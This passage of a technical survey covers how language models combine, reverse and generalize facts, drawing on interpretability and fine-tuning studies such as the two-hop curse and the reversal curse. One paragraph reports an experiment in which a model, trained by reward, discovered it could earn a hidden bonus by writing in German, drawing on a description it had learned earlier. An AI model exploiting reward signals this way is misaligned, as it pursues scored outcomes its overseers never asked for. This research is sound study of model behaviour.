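If a model works hop by hop, the bridge should always become readable before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* tested this on questions with up to four hops, again using Patchscopes. For questions the model answered correctly, the table compares the average layer at which the first bridge became readable, at the end of the starting entity's name, with the layer at which the answer became readable, at the last token.

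| Hops | Llama 3 8B: first bridge | Llama 3 8B: answer | Llama 3 8B: questions with answer first | GPT-J 6B: first bridge | GPT-J 6B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% | 5.4 | 9.5 |

The two-hop averages agree with the earlier account, but in Llama 3, the answer appeared before the bridge in more than a third of individual two-hop questions and in most four-hop questions. There was a hint of this in Biran and colleagues' data too. In three of their six models, the answer became readable at the last token slightly earlier on average than the bridge did.

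The case is weaker than it looks from the percentages. In GPT-J, an older open model, the answer did not appear before the bridge on average for any number of hops. The measure can also count chance matches, because a single match at an early layer is enough, and Patchscopes output from early layers is noisy and often mentions well-known countries and cities. When the researchers discarded the outputs least related to the question, the gap between Llama 3's four-hop averages narrowed, to 5.9 for the bridge and 5.8 for the answer under one filter, and 5.9 and 5.1 under another. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found the expected order in a model trained for the experiment, with the bridge in place by layer 5 and the answer gaining probability afterwards.

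*Layer-Order Inversion* explains the pattern by proposing that early layers recall many related items at once, possibly including the answer, and that attention in later layers picks out the one that fits. The probability of the right answer is then a sum over routes. In simplified form, with q as the share of the hop-by-hop route,

P(answer) ≈ q × P(every hop succeeds) + (1 − q) × P(direct recall succeeds)

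The formula also suggests why longer chains might rely more on direct recall. If each lookup succeeds 80% of the time, two in a row succeed 64% of the time and four in a row only 41%. The success rate of direct recall doesn't depend on the number of lookups in the same way.

To test whether the early appearance of the answer matters, the researchers corrupted hidden states at different tokens and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early-layer states near the end of the prompt mattered more than those at the starting entity, and their effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 they mattered much less. This doesn't fit the theory well, because the answer appeared early on average in Llama 3. Early recall may well influence some answers, but the model doesn't necessarily use an answer just because it is readable at layer 4.

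Biran and colleagues think back-patching gives the bridge another chance to reach the second fact. *Layer-Order Inversion* instead suggests that it strengthens the early recall of later items, including the answer. Both explanations predict that back-patching will help, so its success can't show which is right.

### More than one route

Other studies also find that models don't always go through the bridge, the intermediate item that connects the two facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick scored how clearly this item showed up in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights when it answered correctly. For 82% of examples, the score was either close to zero or fairly high. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite nearly always appeared first. Directors appeared less consistently in the task about films.

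They found a partial explanation in how the model represents words. For some tasks, adding one fixed list of numbers to the representation of the input brings it close to the representation of the answer. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate item. Accuracy was only weakly related to the trace, so going through the intermediate item was not clearly more reliable than going directly to the answer. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that correct answers on Yang and colleagues' prompts consistently reflect a direct link from the first item to the last.

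*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives a reason for caution when the logit lens shows no trace of a bridge. Shi used 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion weights, could state correctly. The logit lens usually ranked the right item among its top ten when the model was about to state the fact, but almost never did, at any layer from 8 to 26, when the same item served as a bridge. A reader relying on the logit lens would conclude that the bridge was absent. Khandelwal and Pavlick's finding is better supported than one based on the logit lens alone, because they got similar results with Patchscopes and with an intervention.

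Shi also tested when the second lookup happens, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Shi took the state that a model forms when it reads the bridge entity's name in a neutral sentence, and inserted it at the end of the description in a two-hop question. In Qwen2.5, the insertion helped about equally at any layer from 2 to 10, and then helped less and less at later layers. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, as in the storage calculation, the benefit should have shrunk steadily from the start. The plateau suggests that few second lookups begin before about layer 10.

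In a separate experiment, Shi stopped all later tokens from attending to the bridge from a chosen layer onwards. Qwen2.5 still depended on the bridge until layer 24 of 28, so the second hop seems to draw on it over many layers. Surprisingly, blocking it early removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers across the three models. The remaining answers may have come through a direct association, or the information may have reached the last token through other words in the prompt.

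Giving the models a cleaner representation of the bridge entity helped, but they still failed on roughly a third or more of the questions. When Shi inserted a ready-made state for a different bridge entity into the unmodified models, they correctly answered 57% to 68% of the questions about that entity, compared with 43% to 51% of the original questions, where they had to work out the bridge themselves.

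## Facts learned in separate documents that fail to combine

In most experiments that teach a model two invented facts in separate documents, the model can state each fact but can't combine them unless it writes out its steps.

### The invented chatbots

Berglund and colleagues ran the first test of this kind in 2023, on models that are now several generations old. They invented seven chatbots and wrote a description of each. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark answers with a country's international calling code, and Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective. They fine-tuned models on the descriptions, without any example answers from these seven chatbots. They then asked the models to answer questions as one of the chatbots, which is harder than repeating its description.

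In the easier version, the prompt named the chatbot, so the model needed only one description to answer. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, still scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before training. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in their scoring. Replacing the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised accuracy to 17%. Adding examples of other chatbots performing their tasks did not raise accuracy above the baseline unless the training text also contained paraphrases. One likely reason paraphrases help is that a model can learn to predict a repeated sentence word by word, whereas varied wordings favour learning what they have in common. The difficulty was in using the descriptions, since even the smallest models learned to recite them when asked in new ways.

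The harder, two-document test referred to Pangolin as Latent's assistant. LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, averaged 9% accuracy across seven very different tasks. A model that answered every Pangolin question in German and failed the other six tasks would average 14%. With one particular prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of Pangolin's questions in German, which is hard to explain unless they had connected the two documents.

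Even rare successes in such a test can matter if later training rewards them. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights on the chatbot descriptions, then trained it by trial and error to write film reviews. Each review earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for being in German, although the prompt never mentioned German. After 500 training steps, the model wrote in German 88% of the time. A second model, trained without the descriptions of Pangolin, never found the larger reward.

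### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni and colleagues built a cleaner test from plain facts by inventing 693 triplets of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birth city, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. Every name is a single token, so the model can answer in one forward pass.

The researchers divided the triplets into two groups:

| | Single facts | Two-hop answers with written steps | Two-hop answers without written steps |
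|---|---|---|---|
| 450 triplets | Training | Training | Training |
| 243 triplets | Training | Test | Test |

The first group gave the models practice at combining facts. If they learned a general method from it, the method should also have worked on the other 243. The researchers put every question and answer into 30 different wordings, which made 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples. (The 4 and the 2 count the kinds of question used in training, with two kinds of single fact for every triplet.)

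Four models learned the single facts in training: Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they wrote out their steps, but were at chance when they had to answer immediately.

The researchers checked for partial success with the loss, which for a single answer is

loss = −log P(correct city)

A model that considers 243 cities equally likely has a loss of −ln(1/243), or about 5.5. If the model had partly inferred the answer and gave the correct city a probability of 2%, the loss would drop to 3.9, even if the model always ranked another city first. Balesni and colleagues found no such drop. Throughout training, the two open models had almost the same loss on the correct cities as on cities shuffled between questions.

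The result did not depend on the exact mix of examples. Llama's immediate answers stayed at chance when the researchers removed the examples with written steps, or all the two-hop examples, although its answers with written steps became much worse.

The models' success with written steps shows that they had learned both facts, understood the question and could use each fact when they needed it. But they apparently couldn't find Hay and then use Hay to find Showing within a single forward pass.

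### Two failed repairs

Balesni and colleagues tried to keep the model from finding the bridge too late by controlling which layers learned which facts. They first trained Llama on facts like Russ's marriage, changing only the weights in roughly the first 12 of its 32 layers, and then on birth cities, changing only the next 12. They then trained all the layers on two-hop questions. They went through these three stages twice so that the model would not forget what it had learned in the earlier ones.

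Training in stages made the model somewhat worse at recalling single facts and at reasoning in writing. Restricting which layers could change slightly lowered the loss on immediate two-hop answers, but the loss stayed close to chance. The researchers conclude that storing facts in the right order is not enough. Their evidence is good but incomplete, because the third stage could change any layer and may have disturbed the order. Training the early layers on a fact also doesn't guarantee that the model can retrieve the fact before the later layers run.

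In the other repair, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge. In the question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the hidden state at the end of "Russ's spouse" should contain Hay. They added a second term to the training objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + c × bridge loss

The bridge loss applied to the state after layer 10. One version used the logit lens and penalized the model if that state did not predict the word "Hay". The other penalized it if the state did not resemble the list of numbers that represents "Hay" in the model's input. The constant c weights the second term, and the researchers chose the values that worked best, 0.01 for the first version and 0.1 for the second.

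Neither version helped. The models learned to represent the bridge as required on the training questions, where the bridge loss reached zero, but on new questions the loss stayed near chance. With the logit lens, it was around 10, meaning the state gave the right name a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The models had evidently memorized which name to represent for each training question without learning to look up the spouse at that point.

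The second repair was meant to test whether a model that represents Hay can go on to find Showing, but it is less informative than it seems because the model never represented Hay on the test questions. Balesni and colleagues also point out that the extra term rewarded the model for finding the bridge but not for using it.

### Both facts in one document

The models did better when the two facts appeared together. In one experiment, Balesni and colleagues put both facts in a single training document, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. Llama then answered some held-out two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. It also answered some correctly without this training when the researchers put the facts in the prompt, mixed in random order with the facts from ten other triplets.

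When both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve anything from its weights to combine them, because its attention layers can move the information directly from one sentence to the other.

Success is harder to interpret when both facts appear in one training document. Training on a document that mentions Russ and then Showing makes Showing more likely whenever Russ appears. The model could learn this direct association and never use Hay. Researchers try to exclude the same shortcut from tests on real facts. The researchers always put the facts in logical order, because a model that learns to go from A to B often can't go from B to A.

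They also put other text between the two facts. A few sentences about Russ's height and the couple's climbing trips made little difference. When each document also contained three other triplets, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten others, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss was still slightly lower than for random answers.

Even these results don't prove that the model combined the facts. A document with Russ's triplet and three others mentions four cities, so a model that only remembered which cities appeared there could guess among them and be right 25% of the time. When a reader raised this objection online, Balesni and colleagues agreed that success with both facts in one document probably doesn't count as true reasoning, and wished they had compared their results with random choice among the names in the document. The reader then repeated the experiment with three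 extra triplets and, in one run, got about 25%, compared with about 5% in the paper. The reader took this as a sign of real two-hop reasoning, but guessing among the four cities would give the same result. The reader also suggested a better check, which is whether the model names the right city more often than each of the wrong ones from the same document.

Putting facts together in training doesn't always help a model combine them. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) invented people with names like XenoGlimmer and gave each a birth year between 1991 and 2010. The table gives the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights on three tasks.

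| Task | Guessing | Facts in separate documents | Facts side by side in training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether two people share a birth year, given each person's year | 50% | 50.8% | 51.8% | 100% |
| Give a person's birth year, given someone else's year and that the two share it | 5% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 100% |
| Say whether two people share a birth year, given that each shares it with a third person | 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 89.3% |

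Placing the facts side by side made almost no difference, and four other models gave similar results. A direct association would explain much of the apparent conflict with the result for Russ and Hay. In the first and third tasks the answer is yes or no, and remembering that two names appeared together isn't enough to choose between them. In the second task the answer is a year that appears in the document, but the training text seems to give the year before it names the person in the question, which is the wrong order for learning to recall the year from the person's name.

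When Hu and colleagues trained the model to recall the relevant facts in writing before answering, it compared two people's birth years with 93.5% accuracy. On the other two tasks it stayed close to guessing because it never recalled the right intermediate person, so those failures don't show much about combining facts in a single forward pass. The birth-year task is the better parallel to Russ and Hay, since the model could use both facts in writing but not when it had to answer immediately.

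### One invented fact and one real fact

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, the first version of their paper, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) suggested that failing to combine separately learned facts might be a fundamental limitation of language models, a stronger conclusion than they draw now. Their results on real facts seemed to fit this. Without writing out intermediate steps, Llama 3.1 405B got every question wrong in about half of the categories they tested, even though they counted only questions whose individual facts it knew. They suspected that its successes in other categories came from facts that had appeared together in training.

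The revised version adds an experiment that changed this conclusion. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts that linked a fictional person to something real, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model already knew from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked it who created Nadia's favourite programming language. Because Nadia is fictional, no document could have connected her with Odersky.

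The experiment used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, and the questions covered 63 combinations of relations. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and answered direct questions about the real entities about 65% of the time. If the two lookups had worked as well together as they did separately, two-hop accuracy would have been about

0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64

The observed figure was about 20%, or less than a third of that. The model could combine the facts, but not reliably.

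Some of the 20% must also be luck, since a model can sometimes guess a well-known language's creator or a bridge's city. The loss is more convincing evidence, because a model that only favours popular answers would have the same loss when the researchers shuffle the correct answers between questions. The loss on the correct answers was well below the loss on the shuffled ones, so the model had used the connection between each person and the right entity.

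Shi repeated this test in November 2026 on 1,380 questions, and also asked them before teaching the models the invented facts:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop accuracy before fine-tuning | 8% | 9% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| After fine-tuning with the input-word bridge loss | 17% | 11% |
| After fine-tuning with the logit-lens bridge loss | 22% | 20% |
| Second fact asked directly | 67% | 66% |

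The first row allows a rough correction for guessing. Let g be the accuracy from guessing, d the accuracy when the second fact is asked directly, and a the observed two-hop accuracy. If guesses work as often after training as before, the share of questions on which the model combines the facts is

(a − g) / (d − g)

This is (17 − 8)/(67 − 8), or about 15%, for Llama and about 4% for Qwen. Balesni and colleagues ran this experiment only on Llama, and the ability looks much weaker in Qwen, a second model of similar size.

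Of the two bridge losses that had failed on wholly invented facts, the input-word version again added nothing with a real bridge entity, and the logit-lens version added a few points. Shi's method, which trains the model to represent the bridge entity as it would if it had just read the bridge's name, reached 49% for Llama and 41% for Qwen. Much of the shortfall after ordinary fine-tuning therefore comes from how the model learned the invented fact rather than from a general inability to reason in two steps.

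*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that newer models also combine real facts at moderate rates without writing out intermediate steps. The name "two-hop curse" is still used, but it now describes a failure under particular conditions.

### A bridge learned as an output

Balesni and colleagues hypothesize that the two facts fail to combine because the model learns the name they share as an output in one and as an input in the other. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, training adjusts it to produce the word "Hay". When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, the word "Hay" is already in the text, and training adjusts what the model does after reading it.

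A two-hop question needs both lookups at once. The first lookup leaves the model in a state suited to producing the word "Hay", but the second may respond only to the state that results from reading "Hay". Training on single facts doesn't make these two states alike.

The hypothesis explains several of the results. Writing out the steps works because the model produces "Hay" as a word and then reads it back. Training on both facts in one document has some success because the model can go directly from Russ to Showing. The hypothesis also explains why putting the facts in the right layers achieved so little, since the second lookup still wouldn't recognize what the first one produced. Other researchers have tested the idea by changing what a model learns about the bridge. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, for example, finds that small networks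 can combine facts when their training includes examples that map each bridge entity to itself.

A related explanation is that a model must store each fact twice, once for each position in a chain, to answer two-hop questions without writing out the steps, but not when it writes them out. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measures how much networks of different sizes can learn, and its results fit this explanation.

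Neither explanation easily accounts for the Nadia and Scala example. The model learned Scala only as an output in the invented fact, yet it sometimes used Scala as an input to find Odersky. Something about a real entity must help the model connect the two roles. Jiahai Feng and colleagues have proposed that pretraining, the original training on a large collection of text, prepares a model to use new facts in this way. When a reader asked Balesni and colleagues why real facts should be different, they replied that they had no good explanation, but suggested that a bridge entity may need to appear in many facts, sometimes first and sometimes second, before a model can use it in both roles.

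### Whether fine-tuning is to blame

If fine-tuning stores facts differently from pretraining, the failure with Russ and Hay has little bearing on what models learn in the usual way.

Balesni and colleagues have two replies to this objection. First, they used 30 wordings of each fact so that the models would learn the fact and not just the sentence, and the models' success when they wrote out the steps suggests that this worked. Second, they point out that models have another weakness, failing to reverse a fact from "A is B" to "B is A", whether they learned the fact in fine-tuning or in pretraining, so the two kinds of knowledge are similar in at least one relevant respect.

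But the experiment with Nadia weakens a simple version of the objection. If fine-tuned facts were useless for two-hop questions, the model could not have used the invented fact about Scala. The researchers also found that none of the differences in learning rate, number of passes through the data or use of paraphrases explained why this experiment succeeded and the earlier one failed.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* provides more direct evidence, because its small models learned every fact during pretraining, from five differently worded biographies of each invented person. The models recalled up to 97% of the single facts about held-out people, who had never appeared in a combined statement, but scored about 1% on two-hop questions about them, even after further training on two-hop questions about other people. The result was the same for models with 124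 million, 354 million and 774 million weights.

So the failure can occur without fine-tuning. But these biographies are much less varied than ordinary text. They describe each person through only six attributes and two relationships, and more varied text might have taught the models to combine facts.

One reader of Balesni and colleagues' work ran a small test of this using groups of matching items, such as a country, a colour, a number and an animal. A group of six items has 30 links from one item to another. The reader trained a model with 70 million weights on only 12 of these links and reports that it could then follow links that were not in its training data. A larger model failed, but the reader had trained it with a lighter method that changes fewer weights. The results are preliminary and appear only in an online comment, but they suggest that even a very small model can connect separately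 learned facts when each item takes part in several of them, which Hay never did.

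## What learning one fact does to related answers

When a model learns a new fact in training, only some of its related answers change. A model that learns where someone lives may correctly infer which language is spoken around them, yet fail to name the person when asked who lives there.

### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about them, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". They worded each fact in 30 ways. The name always came before the description for some facts and after it for others. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

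| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For the facts that put the name first, the researchers also checked whether training had at least made the right name more likely to follow its description. The right name was no more probable than a random name from the same data. A larger dataset, other model sizes and paraphrases didn't help, though paraphrases had helped in the tests with invented chatbots.

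The model can handle the logic, since it easily reverses a fact given in the prompt. It fails to reverse a fact learned in training because a sentence that starts with Barrington's name trains it to produce the film after the name, but gives it no practice at producing the name after reading about the film. Balesni and colleagues suspect a similar mismatch when a model fails to combine two invented facts. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes a related cause, that transformers represent the same concept inconsistently in different parts of the network.

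Real facts show the same asymmetry. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though Berglund and colleagues allowed it ten attempts. This evidence is weaker, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in training, and GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals. But early Llama models, which were not trained to withhold such information, were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

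Some facts aren't true in reverse. For example, every violinist is a musician, but not every musician is a violinist. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes more generally that swapping A and B doesn't always produce a valid inverse. The invented celebrities avoid this problem because each description fits only one person.

The failure persists in newer small models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, had near 0% accuracy after ordinary training. Hiding parts of each sentence and training the model to restore them raised accuracy to 45% on the invented celebrities and 17% on comparisons between nonsense words. Accuracy fell back to 0% if the model never had to restore the first item in the sentence. The network's internal representations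 of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, so the model had probably stored a second fact instead of learning to reverse the first. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, improved results by also training on text in reverse order with the names kept intact, which supplies the reversed fact more directly.

### Sorting, comparing and searching

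Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested other uses of a stored fact in a 2023 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then trained them further on questions about some of the people and tested them on others. The models could recall almost everyone's birth month and 98% of university majors, so missing facts can't explain many of the wrong answers. The researchers gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score so that majors could be compared.

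| Question | Guessing | No written steps, 10,000 people in training | No written steps, 50,000 people | Written steps, 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 75.9% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was this person born in a later month than that one? | 54.2% | 65.4% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Is this person's major luckier than that one's? | 50.5% | 52.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
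| By how much is it luckier? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The first question only requires sorting twelve months into two groups, so 10,000 people should have been far more than enough to learn it. Accuracy at comparing majors stayed close to chance even with 2.5 million training examples. In the last column, models wrote down the months or majors before answering. Practice at this barely improved their answers when they responded immediately. Similarly, Hu and colleagues' models could compare birth years only after writing them down.

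The models sometimes failed to give part of a fact that they could state in full. For example, a model could give a full birth date, such as October 2, 1996, but fail when asked for only the year. In the biographies, the year always came after the month and day, so the model had presumably learned to produce the year only after producing them.

Models had the most trouble searching in reverse. They almost never produced a person's name, even when the question gave the person's birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They improved only if the biographies had placed some of these details before the name.

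GPT-4 had similar difficulties. It gave the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. Without writing out birth dates, it correctly compared 71.1% of pairs of celebrities born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it had seen fewer examples from that decade. It may also be that a rough idea of when people were born is enough to compare those born decades apart, but not those born two years apart.

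GPT-4 could sometimes work around the problem by writing out the steps. To find the Bible verse before a given one, it wrote down the verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the verse with that number. The researchers last tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 in May 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do.

### Equality, order and inclusion

In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) blame the reversal curse on the word "is", which can express equality or merely introduce a description. To avoid this ambiguity, they added new tokens to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained only the list of numbers that represents each one. The training examples were yes-or-no questions about whether one item was equal to, smaller than or contained in another.

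Llama was first trained on the order of ten items only through true statements about neighbours, such as that the first is smaller than the second. It then correctly accepted at least 97% of the true statements about items further apart. But it also accepted nearly all the reversed statements, getting only 1% of them right, so it had probably learned to accept everything rather than to work out the order.

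Adding false statements to the training made the test more informative. Llama was then right 61% of the time about items two places apart and 90% of the time about items nine places apart. It seems to have placed the items along a line, where distant positions are easier to tell apart. Longer chains should have been harder if it were linking neighbours one by one. The trained representations resembled those of ordinary numbers when the researchers averaged them over ten runs and plotted them. For chains of equal items, accuracy was 57% with two links and 45% with four, compared with about 50% for guessing.

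Llama also did better than guessing at reversing an equality, with accuracy between 62% and 75%. Mistral reached 65% in one version of the test and fell below 50% in the other. Shaki and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a linguistic phenomenon, but their test is much easier than the original because both items appear in the question, so the model only has to judge the statement, not produce a name. The ambiguity of "is" also can't explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed to reverse a sentence saying that someone "was born on" a certain date.

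### Where a new fact has to be stored

Other answers do change, as in the example of Nadia and Scala, where a model sometimes combined an invented fact with one it already knew. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) examines how this works in OLMo, an open model with 7 billion weights. For example, the researchers taught the model that John Doe lives in Tokyo, then asked it which language people in his city speak.

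They propose that three groups of components work together. Fine-tuning changes the weights of one group so that "John Doe" leads to "Tokyo". When the model receives the question, components upstream of this group form a representation of John Doe and pass it to the group. Downstream components then turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". Fine-tuning doesn't need to change the upstream or downstream components significantly, because they already do this for other people and cities.

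The researchers looked for each group by intervening in the model. A component that stores the fact should improve the answer when its fine-tuned weights replace the original ones and everything else stays the same. A downstream component should help with its original weights, provided it receives the input it would get in the fine-tuned model. For upstream components, they checked whether disabling one did more harm when later layers had their fine-tuned weights. (In practice they used a faster approximation to these interventions.)

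In the question about John Doe's language, the new fact is the first step of the reasoning. The model stored it mainly in the MLPs of the early and middle layers, at the tokens of his name, and retrieved the language in late layers at the last token. The researchers also taught the model facts that serve as the second step. For example, it learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and was then asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. In this case, the model used a copy of the new fact stored in the late layers.

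To test this, they repeated the training with some layers frozen, which kept them from changing. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the possible answers. An average of 0 means the right answer always came first. Without learning the facts, the model averaged above 9.

| Layers frozen during training | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
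| First 24 of 32 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

With either set of layers frozen, the model could still recall every new fact perfectly, but it could no longer use the facts in one of the two positions. When the model learns a fact, nothing indicates which position a later question will need, and ordinary fine-tuning apparently stores the fact in both sets of layers.

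This map matches the layers that Balesni and colleagues chose when they tried and failed to store two invented facts in the right order. But in every John Doe experiment, the model had learned one of the two facts in pretraining, so it already had components that could use that fact. The experiments also succeeded only at certain learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and Feng and colleagues concentrated on the rates where success was most reliable.

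### Facts before implications

For this to work, fine-tuning must store John Doe's city in a form that the downstream components can use. Feng and colleagues think pretraining prepares for this whenever a model reads an implication of a fact it already knows. For example, a model might learn that someone lives in Tokyo and then read that this person speaks Japanese. It could memorize the language as a separate fact, but it could also learn to derive "Japanese" from the stored city. If it reads about the language first, it has no stored city to derive it from.

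This predicts that the order of the training data matters. The researchers tested this by inventing two verbs, "dax" and "wug", and assigning each city a random animal. If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained copies of OLMo on the same statements in different orders, then taught each copy "dax" facts about new people and tested whether it could supply the matching animals.

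The models that saw the facts first, or facts and implications mixed together, did well. The model that saw all the implications first did much worse, although it had learned the training statements just as thoroughly. It still improved slightly, which the hypothesis doesn't explain. The researchers attribute this improvement to another, unknown mechanism.

If a model learns the facts first and the implications second, the change in its weights during the second stage should contain the new downstream components. The researchers tried to transplant that change. They trained another copy of the original model on facts that assigned people to different cities, then added the change to its weights:

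new weights = weights after the different facts + (weights after original facts and implications − weights after original facts)

The receiving model had not been trained on any statements about animals. The transplant improved the average rank of the right animal for each person's new city from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, the researchers transplanted the change from a model that had learned the implications without the facts. The rank was then 8.38, so training on animals alone didn't explain the improvement. The transplant also carried over some memorized answers about the original people, which had an average rank of 3.30. The researchers also saw the effects of data order and transplantation in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.

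### How training fills in a missing answer

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar inference in a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. The network learns which cities many people live in, but learns the languages of only some of them. If everyone in Paris whose language it has learned speaks French, it should infer that Raul, who also lives in Paris, speaks French.

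The network has a single attention layer. Its value matrix extracts information from the tokens in the question, and its output matrix turns that information into scores for the possible answers. Huang and colleagues show that training these two matrices separately leads to a different solution from training their product as a single matrix, even though both setups can represent the same solutions. Theorists often train the merged matrix to simplify their calculations.

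Many sets of weights can fit the training data equally well. Once a network gets every training example right, further training tends toward the set with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that separate right from wrong answers by a given margin. That sum covers the entries of a merged matrix, or the entries of both matrices if they are separate. When they are separate, keeping the sum small means keeping the nuclear norm of their product small.

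The nuclear norm measures how much separate structure a matrix contains. Any matrix is a sum of non-overlapping patterns, each made by multiplying a list of row values by a list of column values, and the nuclear norm is the total of their strengths. It tends to be small when many entries follow from one shared pattern.

A simplified example shows what this does. Each entry is the strength with which a person's name pushes the network towards an answer. Training has set three entries to 1, and x is the one it has never seen:

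| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The sum of squared entries is 3 + x², which is smallest when x = 0. The merged matrix therefore contains no information about Raul's language.

For a two-by-two matrix, the square of the nuclear norm is the sum of squared entries plus twice the size of the determinant, which here is x − 1:

(nuclear norm)² = 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|

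This is 5 at x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 4 at x = 1. The two separate matrices therefore converge to x = 1 and connect Raul with French as strongly as they connect Alice with French.

The network treats Raul like Alice because doing so takes a smaller sum of squared weights than leaving his language blank. When x = 1, the whole table is one pattern, the list (1, 1) for the people multiplied by the list (1, 1) for the answers, and the squares of those four numbers add up to 4. When x = 0, the network needs a second pattern to make Raul an exception, and the smallest possible sum rises to about 4.47.

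Now suppose that there are three people like Raul for every one like Alice. The same calculation gives x = 1/√3, or about 0.58. In general,

x = √(people with known languages / people without), up to a maximum of 1

This equals the minimum margin that Huang and colleagues prove for their network under some technical conditions. The margin depends on the ratio between the two groups and never reaches zero if there is at least one complete example.

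An experiment confirmed the difference. Both versions were trained on 80 people and 20 pairs of facts and implications, with one complete example for every four people, and both fitted the training data perfectly. The version with two matrices also gave the right implication for everyone else, while the merged version did no better than guessing.

The network in this theory links Raul directly to French because his name shares a pattern with Alice's. It never looks up Paris and then its language, so the process is closer to a shortcut than to the two lookups that Feng and colleagues found in OLMo. The proof that two matrices generalize also assumes fixed attention and a single layer. Because the theory covers examples trained together, it doesn't explain why the order of facts and implications matters.

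### The same calculation applied to reversal

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, use this theory to explain why facts don't reverse and to propose a remedy. Suppose a network learns that Alice's husband is Bob:

| | After reading "Alice" | After reading "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Produce "Alice" | not trained | x |
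| Produce "Bob" | 1 | not trained |

With only one entry trained, there is no pattern to complete, and the smallest weights leave x at zero. Adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" fixes this. They contain no information about the marriage, but they fill in the two untrained entries. The table then has the same form as the one for Alice and Raul, and minimizing the nuclear norm makes x positive.

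In practice, this raised the accuracy of a language model with 1 billion weights from near zero to as much as 50% on reversed questions about real-world relations, even though the training data contained no reversed facts. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore seem to have overstated the problem when they called reverse search a fundamental limitation of models that read from left to right. However, the theory assumes that the network represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". One of the suggested statements, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", also comes fairly close to stating the reversed relation, though it doesn't mention Bob.

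### True and false associations

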